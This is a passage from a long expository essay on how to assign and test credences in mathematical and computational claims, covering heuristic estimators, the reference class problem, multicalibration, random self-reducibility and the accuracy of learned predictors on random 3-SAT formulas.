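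*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each of the twenty digits has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first four digits are 5, 4, 1 and 9, which move the estimate to 90.5, 90, 86.5 and then 91. After all twenty digits it is 78, the correct sum. The first estimate was 12 too high, but there was never a reason to expect the next digit to move the estimate up or down.

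Formally, if G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, the condition is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The best present guess about a later, better-informed estimate should be the present estimate. The walker's credences have this property at every division.

This gives the third position a way to criticise a credence without knowing the answer and without a class of similar sentences. Someone who says "0.24 now, but I expect to say 0.4 once I have thought about it" should raise the credence now. But an estimator could pass this test by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case and returning its present figure. The 2024 paper therefore also considers an "objective" version, in which the estimator's average error over a known distribution of expressions must be 0, and its errors must be uncorrelated with certain chosen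 predictors. This is very close to Kosoy's condition on tests, so the standard for single estimates again depends on a distribution over instances. Even with that distribution, the standard can be hard to meet. When the task is to estimate the average product of several related bell-curve variables, computing an accurate linear estimator, the simplest kind, is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula.

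A credence can fit the reasons presented and still be poor if someone has selected those reasons, so the estimator needs information about how they were chosen. In the example of the digits, an opponent could give the estimator correct proofs of only the nine digits that are 5 or more. These add up to 60, and the other eleven keep their expected value of 4.5 each, so the estimate rises to 109.5 when the true total is 78. Christiano and colleagues accept that valid arguments sometimes make an estimate worse, and that someone searching for misleading ones will usually find them.

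### How much one outcome can show

If a credence is a judgement about one sentence, the truth value of that sentence should be some evidence of how good the credence was. Suppose one forecaster gives a conjecture a credence of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Each splits $1 between "true" and "false" in proportion to these credences, and they share the $2 in proportion to their stakes on the correct answer. If the conjecture is true, the forecasters get $1.29 and $0.71, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. If it is false, they get $0.33 and $1.67, a ratio of 1 to 5.

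A single outcome changes the odds between the two forecasters only by the ratio of the credences they gave it. A judge who at first thought them equally likely to be the better forecaster should, after a proof of the conjecture, put the odds at 1.8 to 1 in favour of the one with the higher credence, a probability of 64%. The evidence would be weaker still for the sentence about SHA-256, because finding an input that gives all zeros would favour the estimate of 63% over one of 50% by less than 1.3 to 1.

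Many outcomes together can clearly favour one forecaster over another. Suppose one gives a credence of 0.9 to each of ten unrelated conjectures, the other gives 0.5 to each, and nine turn out to be true. The evidence then favours the first forecaster by 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1. But this is evidence about the forecasters' habits, and it leaves open whether 0.9 was the right credence for, say, the fourth conjecture.

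Christiano and colleagues also propose to judge a heuristic estimator on a large collection of examples, some of them kept secret so that nobody can build the answers in. They have many examples to draw on. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the problems. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because nothing yet stops people from finding a plausible argument for a wrong conclusion. On the third position, then, testing a method requires a class of cases, even though a single credence is about only one sentence.

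### Credences stated in advance

Famous conjectures would be good tests of credences stated in advance, but very few such credences exist. Mathematicians have often said whether they believe a conjecture, but they have hardly ever given a dated probability for it.

A bet on the Riemann hypothesis comes close to measuring a credence in a single mathematical sentence. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it to be false and saw no evidence for it. Marcus du Sautoy recounts in *The Music of the Primes* (2003) that Don Zagier bet Enrico Bombieri two bottles of Bordeaux against it in the 1970s. Neither expected a proof soon, so they agreed that Bombieri would win if the first 300 million zeros all lay on the line. They did, and Zagier paid. The equal stakes suggest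 that Zagier's credence was not far from one half, but a friendly bet measures credence only roughly, and this one was settled by the first 300 million zeros rather than the full hypothesis.

Arnaud Denjoy also published a heuristic argument for the Riemann hypothesis in 1931. In this argument, a whole number has the value +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and 0 if some prime divides it more than once. The hypothesis is true exactly when the sum of these values up to N grows more slowly than every power of N with an exponent above 1/2. A sum of independent coin tosses, each counted as +1 or −1, grows this slowly with probability 1. If the values are as unrelated as they look, the credence in the Riemann hypothesis is therefore 1.

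The Mertens conjecture says that the sum stays below √N in absolute value for every N above 1. The same argument gives this conjecture credence 0, because a long enough run of coin tosses will exceed that limit. Computers had confirmed the conjecture for billions of values of N when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted it in 1985. Someone relying on the frequency of success among the checked values would have been almost certain of a false sentence, and the heuristic argument's credence of 0 easily beats theirs. On a conjecture that turns out to be true, a credence of 1 beats a credence of 0.9 by only 1.11 to 1.

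Suppose a forecaster gives each of four conjectures a credence of 0.9, and within a year mathematicians prove one and refute the other three. If we multiply the probabilities each forecaster gave to the four outcomes, someone who said 0.5 each time comes out ahead by about 69 to 1. This may not show that the first forecaster was wrong to say 0.9, because the four might not be a fair sample of the conjectures that people believe. A single counterexample can refute a conjecture, and the one to Euler's conjecture takes only a few multiplications to check. If false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones, a list of those settled in one year will contain a larger share of false ones than conjectures in general, and a forecaster who was right to say 0.9 about conjectures in general could still do badly on it.

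## When the frequency in a class settles the credence for one member

Choosing between conjectures in general and the conjectures settled in one year is an instance of the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a more exact definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek, under which the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes with different frequencies and neither class contains the other.

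In one of Roth and Tolbert's examples, only ten of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid. Ten of the spectators are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he paid is 1% based on the whole crowd, 90% based on the Scouts and 67% based on the Canadians. Roth and Tolbert see no basis for preferring one of these figures.

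The figures imply that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so at least one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Anyone who knows the figures is uncertain about Alfred only until they do the sum, just as they are uncertain about any decidable sentence only until they do the computation that decides it.

Calling the number a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't help because, as *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues, we would still need to know which objective facts should constrain the degree of belief. Treating every probability as relative to a class makes all three figures for Alfred correct, but a ticket inspector deciding whether to stop him needs one number.

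### One formula and two generators

Suppose we are given a 3-SAT formula with 200 variables and 853 clauses, which is about the threshold ratio. It came from one of two generators. The uniform generator picks every clause at random. The planting generator first picks a secret assignment at random, then picks each clause at random from those the assignment makes true.

| Source of the formula | Calibrated credence that it is satisfiable |
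|---|---|
| Uniform generator | about 1/2 |
| Planting generator | 1 |
| A fair coin decides which generator to use | about 3/4 |

Each credence is calibrated for its own generator. But either generator could have produced any satisfiable formula of this size, so the formula alone doesn't establish which one did.

The formula itself does contain evidence about its source. Let n be the number of variables, m the number of clauses, C the number of possible clauses and s the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. The uniform generator produces this particular list of clauses with probability (1/C)^m. The planting generator can produce it only if the secret assignment is one of the s solutions, which happens with probability s/2^n. Any assignment makes 7/8 of all possible clauses true, so the generator then picks the right clause each time with probability 8/(7C). Dividing the planting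 generator's total probability by the uniform generator's gives the likelihood ratio

s / (2^n × (7/8)^m).

The denominator is the average number of solutions of a uniform formula, about 55 billion at this size. If a formula has 55 billion solutions, the ratio is 1, which favors neither generator. If it has 5.5 trillion, the ratio is 100, and someone who started with even odds should be 99% sure that the formula came from the planting generator. If it has 55 million, the ratio is 0.001, so the formula almost certainly came from the uniform generator, although it is satisfiable.

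But calculating the exact ratio requires knowing s, and anyone who knows s already knows whether the formula is satisfiable, so they no longer need a credence. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

Weaker evidence is easier to get. A clause has eight possible patterns of negation, and a given secret assignment makes seven of them true. In four of those seven, any one variable appears with the sign that agrees with the assignment. In a planted formula, each variable therefore appears with that sign 4/7 of the time. To look for this imbalance, one can take the difference between each variable's plain and negated appearances, square it, and add up the squares. The total averages 2,559 for uniform formulas, with a standard deviation of about 256, and about 3,230 for planted ones. A simple count can thus identify the source in most cases. The credence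 of 3/4 is calibrated for the mixture, but a reasoner who does this count can move towards 1/2 for some formulas and towards 1 for others. (The designer of the planting generator can remove the clue by favouring clauses in which only one variable agrees with the secret assignment.)

A reasoner who doesn't know where a formula came from also needs a credence about its source. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the formula was planted with a satisfying assignment, and otherwise treats it as a uniform draw from a class in which half the formulas are satisfiable, should have a credence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 that it is satisfiable. The mathematics does not determine the 20%. Someone might also have built the formula to make a particular predictor fail, in which case that predictor's record on random formulas is very weak evidence that its answer is right.

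### When two predictors disagree

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem becomes less serious when we make predictions about thousands of people, as insurers and hospitals do. Each prediction still depends on a choice of class, but we can test a disagreement that affects many cases.

Roth and Tolbert's argument applies equally well to formulas. Suppose predictors A and B assign credences to the satisfiability of random formulas from the same source. On 20% of the formulas A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.4, and on the rest they agree. Roth and Tolbert treat the formulas on which they disagree as a new reference class. If someone runs a solver on a large sample from this class and finds that 65% are satisfiable, A's credence is 0.15 too high for the class and B's is 0.25 too low. Changing both credences to 0.65 reduces A's Brier score by 0.2 × 0.15², or 0.0045, and B's by 0.2 × 0.25²,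 or 0.0125.

This works whatever the solver finds, because the two credences are 0.4 apart and so at least one of them differs from the true frequency by at least 0.2. When A gives the higher credence on some formulas and B on others, we test the larger of the two groups. Every correction lowers a Brier score, which can't fall below 0, so the process must end.

Roth and Tolbert estimate how many rounds of correction and solved examples it takes to bring two predictors into near agreement when both start with Brier scores of at most 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the procedure needs about 800 rounds and 34,000 examples to bring their credences within 0.05 of each other in 95% of cases, with 95% confidence that it succeeds. The number of examples does not depend on how complicated the predictors are or how much detail they use about each case. Without such a procedure, equally accurate machine-learning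 models often disagree on many individual cases.

In a million formulas, the remaining 5% is 50,000, and the two credences may still differ by any amount on those. The credence in a single named formula is therefore undetermined. Roth and Tolbert accept this and claim to solve the problem only for large numbers of predictions.

The method also needs solved examples from the right source. A solver can provide them for formulas with 200 variables. For formulas too large to solve, the planting generator can produce satisfiable formulas with their solutions, but these belong to a different class with a different frequency.

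### Multicalibration

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no way of dividing it produces parts with different frequencies. This rule is too strict for mathematics, because any class containing both true and false sentences can be divided into the true ones and the false ones. The only homogeneous classes of decidable sentences are therefore those in which the frequency of truth is 0 or 1.

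Multicalibration is a weaker version of the same idea. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced it in 2018 to keep predictions about people accurate within many overlapping groups. It considers only some list F of ways to divide the cases, such as all those that a small circuit can carry out.

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, define it together with a simpler condition called multiaccuracy. With P(x) for the credence and L(x) for the truth value, as before, let f(x) be 1 if x belongs to a group and 0 if not. A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group f on the list,

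|E[f(x) × (L(x) − P(x))]| ≤ ε.

It is multicalibrated if the same holds separately among the cases that receive each credence v:

|E[f(x) × (L(x) − P(x)) | P(x) = v]| ≤ ε.

Suppose a predictor assigns a credence of 0.8 to 100 formulas in a group of 200 and 0.2 to the other 100, and that 50 formulas in each half are satisfiable. The average credence and the share of satisfiable formulas are both 0.5, so the predictor passes the test for multiaccuracy. It fails the test for multicalibration, because only half of the formulas with a credence of 0.8 are satisfiable.

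Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any list of groups and any set of truths, however hard to compute, some multicalibrated predictor is not much more complex than the tests for group membership. It needs only 1/ε different credences, up to a constant factor. The theorem does not cover credences that the predictor uses very rarely, because a few unusual cases can make up most of the cases that receive one.

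### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) takes a related approach, based on whether a test can distinguish a predictor's picture of the world from the truth. The test receives a random case x and an answer, and outputs 0 or 1. The answer is either the real one or the result of a coin toss that gives "yes" with probability P(x), the predictor's probability of "yes" for that case. The predictor is outcome-indistinguishable if, for every test in some class, the probability of a 1 is nearly the same with real answers as with coin tosses.

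The definition also covers mathematics, because the real answers can be deterministic. Dwork and colleagues give an example like the hard-core problem, in which an efficient observer can do no better than assign a credence of 1/2 in every case. No such observer would notice if coin tosses replaced the true answers.

They distinguish four levels, which differ in what else the test can use.

| Level | What the test receives besides the case and the answer | What is known about it |
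|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | equivalent to multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | the credence for that case | equivalent to multicalibration |
| Oracle access | the credences for any other cases it asks about | can require a predictor much slower than the tests |
| Code access | the predictor's program | can require a predictor much slower than the tests |

These conditions are closely related to Kosoy's condition that the error of an optimal estimator must be uncorrelated with every efficient test. Let A(x, 1) and A(x, 0) be the outputs of a test for case x with the answers "yes" and "no". The probability of a 1 with real answers, minus the probability with coin tosses, is

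E[(L(x) − P(x)) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))].

The second factor is bounded and an efficient algorithm can compute it from x, so Kosoy's condition makes the difference negligible. This still holds if the test also depends on the credence P(x), because Kosoy's tests can depend on it too. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) points out that tests that don't depend on the credence give exactly the condition of multiaccuracy. Multicalibration follows from a test that equals 1 when x belongs to a group and P(x) is v, and 0 otherwise. The error within that part of the group is then at most Kosoy's ε(k) divided by the probability that P(x) is v, so it is small unless the credence v is very rare.

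The main difference is how powerful the tests can be relative to the predictor. If the tests are circuits with up to s gates, the standard existence theorem gives a predictor with about s/ε² gates, which is larger than any of the tests. Kosoy requires one polynomial-time predictor to pass every polynomial-time test, including tests that run much longer than the predictor.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, come closer to Kosoy's requirement. They show that for every yes-or-no function there is a size s at which some predictor of that size withstands all tests of size up to s^100, with an error of at most 1/10. The result now appears in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025). As in Kosoy's theorem on advice, the proof uses the fact that a predictor's error can't fall below 0. Any test that defeats a small predictor shows how to improve it, so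 at some size the next large improvement can't exist. The upper limit on s is a polynomial in the input length n, but that polynomial is n^(10^300), so the theorem doesn't guarantee a predictor small enough for anyone to build.

None of these settles the credence in any one sentence, and neither does Kosoy's condition. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can pass every efficient test and still be far from the truth.

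### The objection from hard-coded answers

If a standard of efficiency is to justify intermediate credences, it has to apply to more than one sentence, so we can't avoid averages by asking what an efficient algorithm could achieve on the sentence of interest alone. For any decidable sentence, either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" is perfect, even if nobody knows which. Both programs are very short and finish at once. So it is never correct to say that no efficient algorithm can beat a credence of 1/2 on a particular decidable sentence.

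Orponen, Ko, Schöning and Watanabe offered a way to avoid this in *Instance Complexity* (1994). They consider programs that answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" within a time limit and never give a wrong answer on any input, which excludes the program that always prints "yes". The instance complexity of an input is the length of the shortest such program that answers "yes" or "no" for it.

A program can still contain a hard-coded answer if it outputs "don't know" for everything else, but it must then store the whole question, which takes about 12,800 bits for a typical random formula with 200 variables and 853 clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, the program can instead store one solution, which takes 200 bits, and output "yes" for any formula that this assignment satisfies and "don't know" for all others. No similar shortcut is known that works in general for unsatisfiable formulas. So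 two individual formulas can differ in difficulty, even though a trivial program gets each of them right.

The measure also fits the usual notion of an easy problem. Suppose programs of at most some fixed length, with a fixed polynomial time limit, can settle every case. There are only finitely many such programs, so one algorithm can run all those that never make a mistake and accept whichever definite answer appears. This algorithm solves the whole problem in polynomial time.

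Instance complexity is not very informative for small cases. The number 7614829 takes 23 bits to write down, so a program that recognises it and prints "composite" may well be shorter than one that performs trial division. The exact length also depends on the programming language. Even for large formulas, instance complexity is a length in bits, and there is no rule for turning it into a credence.

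Phillip Rogaway's *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006) discusses the same objection in cryptography. A hash function turns long messages into short strings, for example of 256 bits. There are more 257-bit messages than 256-bit outputs, so at least two of those messages must have the same output. Someone who knows such a pair, called a collision, can use it to break some security systems. Some program of little more than 514 bits simply prints a collision, so cryptographers cannot truthfully say, as they would like to, that no efficient program finds one.

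The usual solution is to choose the hash function at random from a large family, which introduces a distribution much like the one behind the frequency view of credence. But engineers use one fixed function. Rogaway proposed proving theorems that give an explicit method for turning any attack on a security system into a collision for that function. If nobody knows a collision, nobody knows an attack, even though programs that output collisions may exist.

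The same distinction answers part of the objection about credences. A program that prints "composite" does better on 7614829 than the walker's credence of 0.24 that it is prime. But until someone finds a factor, nobody can give a reason for choosing that program over one that prints "prime". We can't fault someone for not using a perfect program they have no way of identifying. This explains why an intermediate credence can be reasonable, but not why it should be 0.24 rather than 0.4, since Rogaway's method was not designed to produce probabilities.

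### Turning a fixed question into random ones

For some problems, a predictor's success rate on random cases determines how far to trust it on any fixed case. These problems have a property called random self-reducibility. *On the random-self-reducibility of complete sets* (Feigenbaum and Fortnow, 1991) informally defines a function as having this property if one can efficiently reduce evaluating it at any given input to evaluating it at one or more random inputs.

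Quadratic residuosity is a good example. Let N be the product of two different primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which makes N a Blum integer. A number x is a square modulo N if, for some whole number r, r² and x leave the same remainder when divided by N. For example, 23 is a square modulo 77, because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. Calculating the Jacobi symbol, which is easy, rules out half of the numbers that share no factor with N. Exactly half of the remaining numbers are squares. Cryptographers believe that for large N it is hard to tell which ones are squares without knowing the two primes.

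Suppose that, for one particular N, a predictor answers this question correctly for 90% of the remaining numbers. Someone wants to know the answer for one fixed x, which may be among the 10% on which the predictor fails. They can proceed as follows.

1. Pick a random number r that shares no factor with N, and toss a coin.
2. Compute the remainder of r² × x on division by N. If the coin landed heads, subtract the result from N. Call the final number y.
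3. Ask the predictor whether y is a square, and reverse its answer if the coin landed heads.

Multiplying by r² never changes whether a number is a square modulo N. Subtracting the result from N always does, because of the way the two primes were chosen. With N = 77, x = 23 and r = 5, step 2 gives 36 on tails, which is a square, and 41 on heads, which isn't. So a correct answer about y always gives the correct answer about x. Whatever x was, y is equally likely to be any of the numbers that pass the Jacobi test, so the predictor has a 90% chance of being right about y.

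The person can repeat this 25 times with new random choices and take a majority vote. For the vote to be wrong, the share of correct answers must fall from an expected 0.9 to below 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, says that the probability of this is at most exp(−2 × 25 × 0.4²) = exp(−8), or about 0.0003. (The exact figure is much smaller, about 1.6 in ten million.)

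This bound holds for every x, including one that an opponent picked because the predictor gets it wrong. The person can apply the frequency to a fixed sentence without assuming that x is typical of any class, because the randomness comes from their own choices of r and the coin tosses.

However, the frequency must be the one for this N. A predictor could be right about 90% of random pairs of N and x by being perfect for 80% of the values of N and guessing at random for the other 20%. If the N in question belongs to the 20%, the vote is worthless. Anyone can produce squares modulo N by squaring random numbers, and non-squares by subtracting those squares from N. Testing the predictor on a thousand of these gives a good estimate of its accuracy for this N, without finding N's prime factors.

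This also limits which credences make sense. A predictor that is right 70% of the time needs 100 repetitions for the same bound of 0.0003, and one that is right 51% of the time needs 40,000. Someone with a calibrated predictor for a given N that typically gives credences of 0.3 and 0.7 can therefore get close to certainty about any x with little extra work, so keeping a credence of 0.7 would waste the predictor. The natural credences to settle on are 1/2, for someone with no useful predictor, and values close to 0 or 1.

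### Counting problems

Many counting problems have the same property because of a fact about polynomials. If g is a polynomial of degree 2, then g(0) = 3g(1) − 3g(2) + g(3), so three values determine a fourth. Suppose we want the value of a polynomial of degree 2 in many variables at a fixed point x, working with remainders on division by a large prime. We pick a random direction r and ask the predictor for the values at x + r, x + 2r and x + 3r. Each of these points is completely random on its own, but the three correct values give the value at x. If the predictor is right at 90% of points, all three answers are right with probability at least 70%, and repeating the procedure raises this as before. A polynomial of higher degree needs more points.

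The permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, is a polynomial of this kind. Goldreich and Rothblum reduced counting cliques in any graph to counting them in random graphs, and Dwork and colleagues use this reduction to show how powerful tests with oracle access can be. In their construction, each function in a series is harder than the one before but can be computed from a few of the previous function's values. A fast test can then check the predictor's answers about a hard function by querying the predictor about an easier one. Some of the answers to these easier questions might be wrong, so the test replaces each question with random ones and corrects the errors. Fast tests can therefore force a predictor to be right about functions that the tests can't compute on their own. Dwork and colleagues conclude that, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every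 problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, in some cases no polynomial-time predictor passes all such tests.

Some questions about Boolean formulas are also random self-reducible. Feigenbaum and Fortnow show this for the hardest problems in two classes, one of which includes the question of whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, and the other whether the number of satisfying assignments is odd. These reductions produce random instances whose distribution need not resemble that of random 3-SAT formulas. Still, the reduction can turn a predictor that does well enough on that distribution into one that is reliable on any fixed formula.

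### Why satisfiability probably lacks this property

Whether a formula has at least one solution seems to be a different kind of question. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if satisfiability, or any other NP-complete problem, had a non-adaptive random self-reduction, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. "Non-adaptive" means that one chooses all the random questions before seeing any answers. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems, starting with P and NP, in which each class contains the one before. Most researchers believe that the classes never stop growing.

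The idea behind the proof is that such a reduction would provide short proofs of unsatisfiability. A solution is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every unsatisfiable formula. Suppose the reduction turns a formula into ten random formulas, and that in each of the ten positions half of the random formulas are satisfiable. To check that the original is unsatisfiable, someone runs the reduction 1,000 times and sends all 10,000 random formulas to a helper who can solve any formula but may lie.

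The helper must supply a solution for every formula they call satisfiable, so they can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Each position should have about 500 satisfiable formulas out of 1,000, give or take 16. To mislead the other person in most of the runs, the helper would have to lie in more than 500 of them, which means at least 50 lies in some position. The count there would be about 50 too low, three times the normal variation. The other person can therefore trust most of the runs, and needs only one extra number for each size of formula, the share of random formulas that are satisfiable. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof of this sort, the hierarchy would collapse.

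Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan extended the result to predictors that are sometimes wrong, and *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) states it formally. Suppose a non-adaptive reduction solves every instance of an NP-hard problem using any predictor that is right about nearly all random instances of some problem in NP. Then, again, every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof, given some extra information for each size. The theorem covers every distribution that an efficient program can sample, so it applies to random 3-SAT formulas at the threshold.

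This does not rule out such a link for satisfiability. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Bogdanov and Trevisan, notes two remaining possibilities. One is that the reduction might be adaptive, choosing later questions based on earlier answers. The argument about the helper then fails, because one lie can change all the later questions and therefore the expected number of satisfiable formulas. In *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues prove that some problems have an adaptive random self-reduction but no non-adaptive one, and that under plausible assumptions some of these problems are in NP. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025) lists work by Ajtai and Micciancio, on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, among the landmark adaptive reductions.

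The other possibility is that the reduction uses the predictor's program as well as its answers. According to *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026), the first step in this direction was a 2018 reduction for a problem about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit.

One can randomise a fixed formula without changing whether it is satisfiable by shuffling the names of the variables and tossing a coin for each variable to decide whether to swap its plain and negated appearances. With 200 variables this gives an enormous number of versions, and one can ask the predictor about 25 of them and take a vote. The vote removes errors that depend on how the variables are labelled. But every version has the same number of solutions and the same pattern of clauses as the original, so they are not random formulas, and the predictor's success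 rate on random formulas doesn't apply to them. If the predictor misjudges that pattern, it will be wrong about most or all of the 25 versions, and the vote will be wrong even if it is unanimous.

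## What learned predictors achieve on random formulas and programs

Nobody knows how to turn a fixed formula into random ones with the same answer, so anyone relying on a learned predictor (a statistical or neural model trained on solved instances) has to ask what its success rate depends on. The model may use features that every formula in a class shares, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. It may also use features that differ between formulas in the class, and only these provide information beyond the class frequency.

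### Predictions at the threshold

Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, generated 1,000 uniform random 3-SAT formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables. They set the number of clauses so that about half the formulas of each size would be satisfiable. They used a solver to test whether each formula was satisfiable, which took a median of ten hours per formula at 600 variables. The solver ran out of time on 117 of the largest formulas, and they counted these as unsatisfiable.

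Their predictor was a collection of 99 decision trees that voted on each formula using 61 features, all of them quick to compute. It was right about 68% to 76% of the formulas, depending on the size. All the formulas of one size have the same number of clauses, so someone who knows only these two numbers can do no better than 50%. The rest must come from the individual formulas. (An earlier predictor reached 86% at 400 variables, but some of its features came from short solver runs, which can settle the smaller formulas outright.)

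Two features are enough for most of this success. The first is computed by letting each variable take any value between 0 and 1 and finding the values that satisfy the clauses by the largest total margin. It measures how much the variables' distances from the nearest whole number vary, relative to the average distance. The second measures the imbalance between a typical variable's plain and negated appearances. Xu and colleagues built a very small decision tree from these two features, using only formulas with 100 variables.

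| Distances from whole numbers | Plain and negated appearances | The tree's answer | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| vary more than average | any | satisfiable | 60–70% |
| vary less than average | unequal | satisfiable | about 50% |
| vary less than average | roughly equal | unsatisfiable | 70–80% |

The tree was right more than 65% of the time at every size. It sorts formulas into three groups, which correspond to credences of about 0.65, 0.5 and 0.25 that a formula is satisfiable. A calibrated forecaster who used these credences would have a Brier score between 0.19 and 0.25, a small improvement on always forecasting 0.5.

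Xu and colleagues conjecture that the tree will predict better than chance however large the formulas become. They also use the share of trees that vote "satisfiable" to measure confidence. The predictor was almost always right when this share was close to 0 or 1, and little better than chance when it was close to one half. They plotted this relationship but did not compute a calibration score. If 80 of 99 trees vote "satisfiable", the proportion of such formulas that are satisfiable could be 70% or 95%, and we can only find out by checking against solved formulas.

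Accuracy can't replace that comparison. The three predictors below each classify 73% of the formulas correctly in a set where half are satisfiable.

| How the predictor assigns credence | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 to its answer every time | yes | 0.197 |
| 1 to its answer on 46% of formulas, 0.5 on the others | yes | 0.135 |
| 1 to its answer every time | no | 0.270 |

The last one scores worse than a person who says 0.5 without looking at the formula.

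Later work raised the accuracy. In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks directly on formulas, without hand-chosen features. They generated 10,000 formulas at each of 11 sizes from 100 to 600 variables, exactly half of them satisfiable. Their two best networks averaged 79% accuracy, against 73% for decision trees, and one reached 84% at 600 variables. A network trained only on formulas with 100 variables, which a solver settles in milliseconds, correctly classified 81% of those with 600. An ordinary image-recognition network, whose output depends on the order of the clauses, never exceeded 50.5%.

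These networks output a probability for each formula, but Cameron and colleagues report only how often the more probable answer was right. They add that, in early results, accuracy varied considerably between sources of formulas.

### Pairs of formulas that differ in one literal

A stricter way to remove the influence of the class is to test a predictor on pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite answers. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) did this with a neural network called NeuroSAT. The paper's generator adds random clauses of varying length until a solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, then reverses the sign of one literal (a variable or its negation) in the last clause. The formula had a solution before that clause was added, and the solution made every literal in the clause false. Reversing one literal makes the clause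 true under the same solution, so the altered formula is satisfiable.

The satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas in a pair have the same number of variables and clauses and the same clause lengths, so a rule that uses only these figures gives both the same answer and is right exactly half the time. NeuroSAT was trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. On new formulas with 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, it was right about 85% of the time, correctly classifying 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues did not measure calibration.

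On a typical satisfiable formula, NeuroSAT outputs "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for several rounds of computation, then switches abruptly to "satisfiable" with high confidence. For 70% of the satisfiable formulas, a complete solution could be read from the network's internal state at that point. It never outputs "unsatisfiable" with high confidence. NeuroSAT is therefore mostly a search procedure that reports whether it has found a solution.

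A solution proves that a formula is satisfiable wherever the formula came from, but the right credence after a failed search depends on the share of satisfiable formulas in the source. Of 100 test formulas, 50 are satisfiable, and the network finds solutions for 35 of them, which the user can check. Of the remaining 65 formulas, 15 are satisfiable, so the credence for each should be about 0.23. If 90 of the 100 had been satisfiable and the network had found solutions at the same rate, it would have solved 63. Of the remaining 37, 27 would be satisfiable, and the right credence would be about 0.73.

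How often the search succeeds also depends on the source of the formulas. Skenderi (2025), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, trained and tested NeuroSAT on four collections of formulas and counted how often it produced a solution.

| Collection | Average clauses per variable | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT near the threshold | 4.59 | 69% |
| 4-SAT near the threshold | 9.08 | 44% |
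| Pairs of the kind used to train NeuroSAT | 6.09 | 73% |
| Formulas with clusters of related variables | 9.73 | 75% |

The collection with the most clauses per variable was the easiest for the network. Skenderi finds that a measure of bottlenecks in the graph connecting variables and clauses predicts the errors much better than the ratio of clauses to variables does, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.32. Four collections are too few to establish this as a rule, but they show that someone who knows only a formula's clause ratio could badly misjudge how reliable the network is on it.

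### A baseline that sees only the class

Many tests mix formulas with different ratios of clauses to variables. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes a benchmark of 3-SAT formulas at 21 ratios, from 3.0 to 5.0, with 16 to 256 variables. Its test set contains 42,000 formulas, or 400 for each combination of ratio and size. On such a test, a rule that uses only the ratio, and not the contents of the clauses, can do very well by answering "satisfiable" below the threshold and "unsatisfiable" above it. The theorem that Gamarnik explains implies that, as formulas grow, the accuracy of this rule tends to 100% at every ratio except the threshold itself.

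One can measure how much a predictor has learned about individual formulas by comparing it with a baseline that reports the share of satisfiable formulas at each ratio. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of formulas at five ratios, with the following shares satisfiable.

| Clauses per variable | Share satisfiable | Baseline credence | Baseline Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
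| 4.0 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| 4.5 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.210 |
| 5.0 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 5.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43% | – | 0.084 |

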